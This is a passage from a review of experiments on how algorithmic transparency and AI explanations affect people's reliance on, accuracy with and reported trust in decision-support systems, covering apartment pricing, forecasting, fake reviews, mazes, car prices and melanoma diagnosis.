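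Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believed they could look up an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

If acceptance were the main cause, though, people who saw the coefficients should also have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments, and in the first two experiments they did not. Acceptance should also have made them more confident, but in the second experiment the harm recurred without higher confidence. Attention is the better explanation, but the experiments recorded only prices and ratings, so they can't show what people noticed. A follow-up could ask participants, after they had priced the apartment, how many bathrooms it had. People distracted by the coefficients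 would often get this wrong. People who had accepted the rule would remember the three bathrooms and defend the price.

### How far the result extends

Participants were lay people who were new to the model, were paid the same whatever they answered, and had no stake in the apartments. The four experiments used three odd apartments, all with too many bathrooms for their size, and two of these were invented and had no true price. This is a narrow basis for claiming that transparency generally makes people worse at catching errors. An experienced estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a warning. But expertise may not be enough, because the 2021 version of the paper cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused tools for interpreting models.

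The model had the number of bathrooms as an input but handled it badly. A missing input, such as the professor's broken leg, is a different problem, and users can spot it from a plain list of inputs without coefficients. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, such a list reduced the errors of people who sometimes knew things the algorithm did not. The two findings are compatible because a list of inputs can prompt people to ask what is missing, while people who see coefficients may instead check a calculation that can be correct and still give a silly answer.

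### Rules that disappoint

The apartment experiments provide little evidence that showing people an algorithm's rule reduces under-use, and in other tasks it has made under-use worse. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) asked people online to forecast demand for ten products. Participants saw each product's demand in ten past periods and made a first forecast, then received advice and could revise it. One group was told only that the advice came from an algorithm. A second was told that the algorithm averaged demand over the ten periods. A third was told that the algorithm was a neural network and read an explanation of its calculations. All three groups received the same advice because the two algorithms produced identical forecasts.

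Demand fluctuated randomly around a fixed level, so the average was the best forecast anyone could make from the data, and the best weight to put on it was 1. People who knew nothing about the algorithm gave it a weight of 0.49. People who knew it was an average gave it 0.37, and their final forecasts had a 21% larger error. They ignored the advice in 42% of decisions, compared with 23% for the first group. They found the algorithm easy to understand, rating their understanding at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 3.7 in the group that knew nothing about it. But people gave the neural network more weight when they read how it worked.

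*Keep It Mystic?*, an earlier laboratory experiment by the same team, also found that explaining a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm improved participants' understanding of it but reduced both their use of it and their performance.

Lehmann and colleagues attribute the effect to disappointment. Participants who considered the algorithm too simple for the task gave it less weight, while those who considered it too complex used it about as much as those who thought it appropriate. But participants gave these opinions after making their forecasts, so some may have justified ignoring the algorithm by calling it too simple.

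A second experiment offers better evidence. The researchers told everyone at the start that demand fluctuated around a constant level, which made averaging a clearly sensible method. Revealing the average then had no significant effect on how much weight participants gave it. The two experiments took place more than a year apart, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that designers who show users a simple rule should also take the easy step of explaining why it is enough. This may also be why the apartment formula did not put people off in the same way, since a price per bathroom and per square foot looks like a serious method, while an average looks like something anyone could have worked out.

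Employees who can see how a rule works can also use that knowledge to argue with it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment at a large fashion company whose employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Employees received recommendations from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales for half the decisions, and from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays for the other half.

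Employees accepted the weighted average's recommendations less often than the other algorithm's. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the weighted average led to more products running out and lower revenue. In interviews, employees described the stories they came up with to explain how the formula had produced a surprising number, and said they overruled it on the basis of these stories. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

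This evidence comes from people doing their real jobs, but it is harder to interpret than the apartment experiments because the two algorithms differed in much more than whether users could see the rule. They used different data, and employees knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues think this endorsement also raised acceptance. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from seeing the rule.

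### When disclosure increases use

A more recent pair of experiments, reported in Pinzger's *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (2025), found that disclosing how an algorithm works can increase reliance on it, at least when people start out knowing almost nothing. Pinzger asked German speakers to play the head of a toy company and make a sales forecast using two others, one from a product manager and one from a data scientist's algorithm. Participants then reported what percentage of weight they had given each.

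In the first experiment, some participants read how the algorithm classified news articles and social media posts as positive or negative, and how its developer kept training and validation data separate. They put 57% of the weight on the algorithm, compared with 56% for people who had not read this (p = 0.597). This analysis of 196 people excluded 104 who failed a question about the algorithm's data, but the full sample showed no difference either.

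The second experiment compared three amounts of information among 90 participants:

| Information about the algorithm | Reported weight on the algorithm | Weight calculated from the forecast chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its existence | 47% | 47% |
| Short description | 60% | 59% |
| Long description with examples | 59% | 59% |

Either description raised the weight by about 12 percentage points (p = 0.005 for the overall difference in reported weight). Here, people's reported reliance closely matched their actual reliance. Pinzger interprets the results to mean that more information increases reliance only up to a threshold.

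The contrast with the first experiment suggests that the threshold may be very low. Even the people in that experiment who learned nothing about how the algorithm worked had read that it combined data from several sources, and they gave it 56%. The group at 47% had read nothing like this. A single sentence about the data may therefore account for most of the difference, by making the algorithm seem better informed than the product manager. Pinzger's descriptions also gave participants no formula to apply to the case in front of them, so they had no calculation to check or simple rule to be disappointed by.

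The toy company was fictional, so there were no real sales figures to compare with the forecasts, and the experiment could not show whether participants who moved towards the algorithm were correcting under-use or starting to over-use it. The algorithm also never made an identifiable mistake. An experiment that included one, as the apartment experiments did, could show whether people who have read a reassuring description still notice when a forecast is plainly wrong.

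## Experiments that explain individual recommendations

Users can check a recommendation against a model's rule only if the rule is as short as a price per bathroom and per square foot. Most modern models are far too complicated for that, so designers often attach an explanation to each recommendation instead. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer might see one of the following:

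| Form of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A bar chart in which large debts count heavily against the applicant and a steady job counts slightly in favour |
| Similar examples | Two past applicants with almost the same details, neither of whom repaid |
| Counterfactual | A note that the model would have recommended approval if monthly debt payments were $400 lower |
| Written reasons | A short paragraph on why the applicant's debts leave too little income for another loan |

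In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) lists attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals as the most common forms of explanation in decision support. For text, attributions are usually highlighted words. Language models have also made it easy to produce written reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

An explanation might help users tell right advice from wrong, or it might just persuade them to accept more of both. Persuasion alone raises users' accuracy mainly when the model is better than they are.

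### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and earlier researchers had paid people to write the fakes. A model that added up a weight for each word in a review was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews, while people working alone did no better than chance. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

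| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy | Points below the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | 35.9 |
| The model's label ("genuine" or "deceptive") | 61.9% | 25.1 |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 17.3 |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% | 14.5 |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 12.4 |

Seeing only the model's label raised participants' accuracy by 11 points, but they still scored 25 points below the model. Even those who also read how accurate the model was scored 12 points below it, missing about a third of the improvement they could have made by copying every label.

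Other participants saw explanations without the label. Some saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted, but not whether each word counted toward "genuine" or "fake". Others saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one. The highlights helped slightly, and the similar reviews made no significant difference. Some of the small gain may have come from the practice reviews. One participant had noticed how often "my" appeared in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern in the others.

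Highlights shown together with the label raised accuracy much more, from 62% to 73%. But they seem to have worked mainly by persuading participants to agree with the labels, which they did 78.7% of the time. Agreeing with that share of labels at random would have given an accuracy of about 71%, close to the 72.5% they achieved. The published agreement and accuracy figures together imply that participants agreed with about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones.

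Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random, which can't help anyone judge a review. People still agreed with the label significantly more often than when they saw the label alone, and agreement reached 73.4%. The real highlights raised agreement further, which Lai and Tan take as a sign that participants found some useful information in them. Participants may have done so, but higher agreement doesn't show that they used the information to catch errors.

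The statement about accuracy was persuasive in a similar way. Falsely telling people that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, still made them agree with the model more than telling them nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when people were also told that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

Persuasion helped these users because the model was more accurate than their guesses. Almost anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their scores.

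### When the model is no better than the user

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments reporting benefits from explanations had almost all used models much more accurate than people, so the best policy was to copy the model. To test whether explanations can do more than encourage copying, they chose cases on which the model and the average person were about equally accurate.

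They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of them, participants decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative, and the model was right on 84% of the reviews. The third used four-choice logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and the model was right on 65% of them. Participants earned money for each correct answer and larger bonuses for high scores. On the review tasks, nobody could earn the larger bonuses just by copying the model.

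Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and one or two sentences supporting the model's answer for the LSAT questions. The researchers took the explanations for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote those for wrong answers themselves, matching the book's tone and length.

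On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. Those who saw the model's recommendation and confidence score got 89%, higher than the model alone, and those who also saw highlights got 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw explanations did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

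When users and the algorithm are equally accurate, persuading users to follow its recommendations more often should leave their accuracy roughly unchanged, because they fix about one mistake for every new one they make. With the hotel reviews, the same change in behaviour would have made users much more accurate.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on this task were obvious to people. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed these mistakes and become more careful.

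To limit persuasion, Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the two most likely answers instead of only the model's choice. In a pilot with beer reviews, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but the explanations also helped less when the model was right. The researchers then explained both answers only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

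The comparison was demanding for explanations because the other group could already use a confidence score to spot doubtful cases. The experiment did not test whether explanations would have worked better than a recommendation alone.

### Making an answer cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a different reason for such disappointing results. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. Following an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much work as answering the question, so many people will skip the argument and accept the AI's answer. If so, explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

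To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes. In large, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised overall accuracy. Writing the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance, even though the list contained the same information.

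A small follow-up made the errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. People were willing to give up more pay for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This fits the idea that they valued the highlighted path for the effort it saved.

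These experiments show that people will use an explanation to catch errors if it makes checking easy enough. But a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because an unbroken path proves that the exit is right. Highlighting the word "my" in a hotel review doesn't prove that the review is fake, since genuine guests also write about "my room". *In Search of Verifiability*, the source of the imaginary users Avery and Blake, argues more generally that an explanation helps a user decide when it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations only describe what influenced the model.

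In principle, explanations that let users verify an answer should also reduce under-reliance, because users can confirm right recommendations as easily as they can refute wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly measured how often people accepted wrong exits, so their experiments provide little direct evidence of this. Their explanations also always showed a valid path for a right exit and a visible mistake for a wrong one, which explanations from real models are not guaranteed to do.

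Even when an explanation contains visible signs of an error, people may not use them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each CV and saw a system's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, including grades, work experience and language skills, had affected the score.

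The researchers had also shifted the bars downwards for the low scores. One applicant had above-average grades and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both lowering their score. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have noticed the problem, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who saw no charts (p = 0.003). This comparison was exploratory, and the "accurate" scores came from the judgements of only six graduate students.

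The charts had no detectable effect when the scores were accurate, so they did not reduce under-use either. Participants' ratings still differed from the accurate scores by about 15 points on average. Hunsicker and colleagues think the mere presence of an explanation may have been convincing. The effort of checking may also have mattered, because comparing five bars with a CV takes more work than noticing a line that runs through a wall.

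### Making people think before they accept

If people don't check an AI system's advice, a designer can try to make them do it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this, known as cognitive forcing functions. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button.

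The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each, they had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. The system identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Its explanations showed how much each suggested replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove:

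| | No AI advice | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the system's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions cut over-reliance by 16 points, with no significant difference among the three designs. But people without advice still did much better on the meals that the system got wrong. For the whole task, including the replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

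Overall accuracy hardly changed, so worse decisions when the system was right must have offset most of the improvement when it was wrong. Judging by the figures, when the system was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing function. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to accept advice in general. Someone who already under-uses a good model could use it even less.

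Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but did not find the task more difficult. They also gave the forcing designs slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often, although neither difference was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their evidence is mostly that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could easily arise because trusting people accept more bad advice, whatever the design.

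Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the system was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole task right for 11% of meals with forcing, up from 2%. The others got better at picking the ingredient to remove, but showed no significant gain on the whole task.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can give fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that such explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including its wrong ones. People over-relied less when they noticed inconsistencies within an explanation or when the model's answer came with clickable sources. Sources also made people rely more on right answers. Users can check an answer against its sources, so this result fits the argument about verification.

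People often cannot check a model's answer, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated that situation. Some participants saw a reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, and others saw an explanation that a model wrote afterwards. Both made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Only a "dual explanation", which, as its name suggests, presents both sides, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explaining two possible answers did not improve accuracy in the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, but their participants could read the whole review or question and judge it for themselves.

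The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which also used LSAT questions. The model was right on 60% of them. The last column of the table combines the published rates into an overall score:

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
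| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people rejected far fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones. This better discrimination raised their accuracy well above the model's own, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The published statistics imply only about 20 participants per group, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

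Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit from written reasons on the same kind of question. This may be because they wrote arguments for wrong answers to resemble those for right ones. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain a contradiction or misinterpret the question, which a careful reader can notice. If that explains the difference, the benefit could shrink as models produce more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

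A larger experiment found that explanations mostly persuaded people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 listings with photographs and technical details, and saw advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right in 75% of cases. Three car experts decided the correct answers.

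Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the technical details alone. Half of each group read a short written explanation for every verdict they saw.

| What participants saw | Right decisions | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
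| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of right decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose by five points from the first group to the last because people accepted more of the model's advice, which was right three times out of four. They accepted about 10 points more of the right advice but also about 8 points more of the wrong advice, so they had not become better at spotting bad advice. Even the best group scored below the 75% it would have reached by always copying the model.

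Written explanations significantly improved people's decisions (p = 0.025, one-sided test), while the benefit of separate verdicts fell just short of significance (p = 0.074). The explanations led people to accept correct advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they rejected wrong advice.

The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they matched. Participants who saw two matching verdicts accepted right advice in 80% of cases, compared with 71% for people who saw only the overall verdict on cars whose separate verdicts matched. They also rejected wrong advice less often, in 25% of cases instead of 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether the two verdicts matched or not, so a match was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants still seem to have treated it as confirmation. The two verdicts also weren't independent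 opinions, because both came from the same language model.

When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference. Ignoring it was reasonable in this experiment, because conflicts did not signal errors. In a system where they do, people might need to be told this or to learn it from feedback.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis of how explanations affect accuracy on classification tasks. People with explained advice did better than people with no advice by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people with unexplained advice by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, explained advice adds about 6 points to what people achieve alone, and the explanation accounts for roughly 1 of them. These estimates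 are rough because the two averages come from partly different studies.

Even the single point may be an overestimate, because weaknesses in some experiments seem to have made explanations look more useful than they are. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear assignment to groups or excluding participants afterwards. In studies with a low risk, explanations added 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). In those with a high risk, they added 0.28.

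The form of explanation mattered little. The average gain over unexplained advice was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag thinks this is because the form matters less than how well it suits the task. With the mazes, for example, the same path helped people when they saw it on the maze but not when they read it as a list.

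Explanations may still change behaviour despite the small average effect. Haag measured the accuracy of people's decisions, so an explanation that made people accept more right and more wrong advice could show no effect. Haag could not test whether the model's accuracy explains the differences between studies, because most studies did not report the necessary figures or were too similar to compare.

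## What users say: explanations, reported trust and willingness to use a system again

An explanation that adds only about one point to people's accuracy could still reduce under-use if it made them willing to keep using a good system. Researchers usually test this by asking participants, after a session with a system, to rate how much they trust it or whether they would use it again. They treat higher ratings as a sign that people will accept the system in practice.

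### What the questions ask

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of teachers who prepare lesson plans with an AI tool, measured trust and intention to use AI with typical questionnaire items. Teachers rated statements such as "I trust using AI-based educational technology in my classroom" and "I will use AI-based technology in my class when available" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Both statements are about AI in general, so a teacher could agree strongly with each and still throw away most of the lesson plans that a particular tool produces.

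Teachers also responded to a third statement, that they would trust an AI tool more if they better understood how it makes decisions. Agreement with this is a poor guide to the effect of explanations, because teachers were predicting their own reactions and may be wrong.

Other researchers average many answers into one score. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) used a 19-item questionnaire by Moritz Körber. It covers how reliable and predictable the system seems, the user's general tendency to trust, their attitude to the system's engineers and their familiarity with automation. An explanation of one recommendation can hardly change how familiar a user is with automation, so averaging all 19 items may understate the explanation's effect on the other answers.

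People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In this experiment, participants seem to have rated accuracy when asked about predictability. One system sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive and was right 3% of the time, while another system was right 97% of the time. The two were equally predictable, because anyone who did the opposite of what the first recommended would also have been right 97% of the time. Yet participants gave the first about 2 for predictability and the second about 3.

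Even specialists do not always distinguish trust from accuracy or reliance. In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed ten students and five engineers with a background in machine learning, after each had used several systems that recognise objects in images. Many said that trust simply meant accuracy, and several saw no difference between trusting a system and relying on it. Only three distinguished the two. One interviewee said he would rely on a system but not trust it, a difference that a single rating could not record.

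Questions about future use have a further problem, because they ask people to predict their own behaviour after perhaps half an hour with the system, and agreeing commits them to nothing. Participants have probably seen few of the system's mistakes by then, and Dietvorst's participants turned away from a good model only after watching it make some. At work, the decision may also depend on things the questionnaire leaves out, such as whether the system saves time or the boss insists on it. High ratings may also fail to replicate, as when people had extra confidence in the transparent apartment model in one experiment but not in the next.

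### A correlation of 0.19

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, selected from 1,305 search results. They report an average correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196 in one table and 0.194 in the text. They call this "weak" in the text, which matches their own scale (0.1 to 0.3 is weak), but "moderate" in the abstract.

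Squaring the correlation of 0.19 shows that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. If half the people in a study saw explanations and half did not, the same correlation would mean that average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher in the first group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen explanations would report more trust about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations had no effect.

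The 0.4 figure for trust is more than four times the 0.09 standard deviations that explanations added to accuracy in Haag's meta-analysis. If both figures were right, explanations would raise people's trust by much more than they improve their decisions. But the trust figure doesn't deserve that much weight, for several reasons.

Results vary across studies, and Atf and Lewis report that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given the spread they publish, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0 and nearly 0.4. Someone designing a particular system therefore learns little from the average, because their explanation might double the typical gain or achieve nothing.

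It is also unclear what the 90 studies, all combined into one figure, have in common. According to Atf and Lewis, 17 focused on data governance and ethics, and 18 on designing interfaces for explainability. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires and 30 with methods such as interviews and observation, which don't naturally produce a correlation.

Reported understanding and trust can also be correlated when explanations have no effect, because users who like a system may say both that they understand it and that they trust it. This seems to have happened in an earlier experiment by Cramer and colleagues, which Papenmeier and colleagues describe, with a program that recommends works of art. People who felt they understood the program trusted it more, but there was no evidence that making it transparent raised their trust.

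The most basic difficulty is that a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who say that interpretable models can also create distrust, because they let users work out whether trust is justified. If explanations of a good model raised trust in ten studies, with a correlation of 0.3, and explanations of a bad model lowered it by as much in ten others, the average correlation would be zero even though the explanations had worked as they should. A positive average like the one Atf and Lewis found could mean that most of the models were good, or that explanations raise trust whether or not the model is good.

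Trust can also depend on who made the tool. Atf and Lewis describe a project by Cech and Wagner in Vienna, in which residents helped create a tool that showed their personal carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how it worked, but this did not noticeably change their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

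### Explanations that make a system look worse

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. The researchers had written the labels themselves, so that 95% were right for half the students and 70% for the other half. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw highlighted areas presented as explanations of the labels. For one group, the highlights marked features that people would look at, such as ears and snouts. For another, they marked patches of fur or trees in the background.

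The students then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly. Those who had seen the senseless highlights expected significantly more mistakes than the other two groups. The type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the differences between students' expectations. Students who had seen sensible highlights did not expect fewer mistakes than those who had seen no explanation.

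Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so these students could see how often the system was right, yet strange explanations still lowered their opinion of it. Nourani and colleagues describe this as underestimating the system. That description fits the students' direct estimates of its accuracy, which were also lower with senseless highlights than with none. It is less clear that it fits their predictions about new photographs. A classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them may well fail when the trees change, and a careful user would expect it to do worse. The classifier did not exist, so its accuracy on new photographs cannot be checked.

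A truthful explanation could still make users abandon an accurate model, because many accurate models use patterns that make no sense to people. Heuer and Breiter's interviewees judged mistakes in a similar way. They forgave a system more easily for confusing a cat with a dog than with an aeroplane, though each counts as one error.

Papenmeier and colleagues separated a system's accuracy from the truth of its explanations, which Nourani's highlights had combined. Participants first sorted 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive on their own, then sorted them again with the system's recommendations. Some saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had driven the system's decision (a "faithful" explanation) or words picked at random. After exclusions, 286 people remained, about 32 in each of nine groups.

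| System's accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Own mistakes corrected after right advice | Right answers dropped after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |

Accuracy affected reported trust the most. The system that was right 3% of the time, which the table leaves out, scored about 2 for trust with or without highlights of any kind. Explanations never raised reported trust. Even faithful highlights lowered it for the best system, while only random highlights lowered it for the middling one. People within a group typically differed by about 0.5, so a drop of 0.3 or 0.4 is not trivial.

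The ratings don't match the last two columns. With the 97% system, the group that reported the most trust was the least likely to follow it into a mistake. The group that saw faithful highlights reported less trust but followed it into mistakes six times as often, so ranking the two groups by survey answers alone would have put them in the wrong order.

That comparison is weak evidence, though. A system that is almost always right gives each participant only about one piece of wrong advice, so 36% and 6% correspond to roughly eleven people and two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous and want others to validate it. Under-reliance was common in every group, with participants keeping at least two-thirds of their own mistakes after the system had recommended the right answer. Neither kind of highlight did much to reduce this.

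More detailed explanations can also do harm. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who had marked one another's essays. An algorithm combined the marks for each essay and corrected them for harsh, lenient or inaccurate markers. Every learner saw the resulting grade. Some also read a paragraph on how the algorithm had calculated it, and others saw that paragraph plus the original marks and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Kizilcec then asked the learners how well they understood the calculation, how fair the process was, how accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. He averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

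| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and how it was calculated | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, calculation, original marks and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Learners who received roughly the grade they had given themselves reported similar trust however much they read. Among those who received a lower grade than they had given themselves, the paragraph restored trust, but adding the extra figures lowered it again. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a moderate amount of transparency.

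The evidence for that rule is weak. The disappointed learners were only part of a sample of 103, split three ways, and the test for whether the amount of information affected them differently was only modestly significant (p = 0.035). The paragraph also assured learners that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders, so it may have worked as reassurance rather than as information. One of the four questions was about understanding, so a clearer explanation would raise learners' "trust" score even if their trust did not change. These learners also could not override the grade they received, so their answers are weak evidence of whether a professional would accept the same algorithm's advice.

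Explanations can also reduce trust when they differ from one another. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), participants compared pairs of explanations about the same student. When the explanations came from two models, participants trusted the models less as the explanations diverged, even where the predictions agreed. When the same explanations were attributed to two human teaching assistants, trust did not change. People apparently expect two colleagues to give different reasons but see such differences between models as a fault.

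### More trust, about the same accuracy

Explanations raised doctors' trust in an AI system in a study by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of skin, first alone, later with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation listed features that dermatologists look for, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined where the system had found them.

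| | Alone | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average for melanomas and moles) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the system's diagnosis without an explanation raised clinicians' accuracy by six points. Adding the explanation raised it by less than one more, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The rise in overall agreement with the system was statistically significant, but the rise in agreement with its wrong diagnoses was not. The system scored 81% on its test images. If it did about as well on the images the clinicians saw, they accepted roughly 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. So even with explanations, they rejected nearly one in five correct diagnoses and accepted two in three wrong ones.

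Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. But the averages published for each phase imply that both ratings rose by only about a quarter of a point, from 6.7 for trust and 7.5 for confidence, which is 3% or 4%. The reported figures are probably higher because they average the percentage change for each image. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (a 100% increase) and another falls from 4 to 2 (a 50% decrease), the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is a 25% increase.

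The explanations may not have caused all of this small rise. The clinicians always saw the unexplained version first and rated the same images in both phases, so they may have become more familiar with the system or more confident about the images. A third set of ratings, from clinicians who saw the unexplained diagnoses twice, would have shown how much of the rise came from the explanations.

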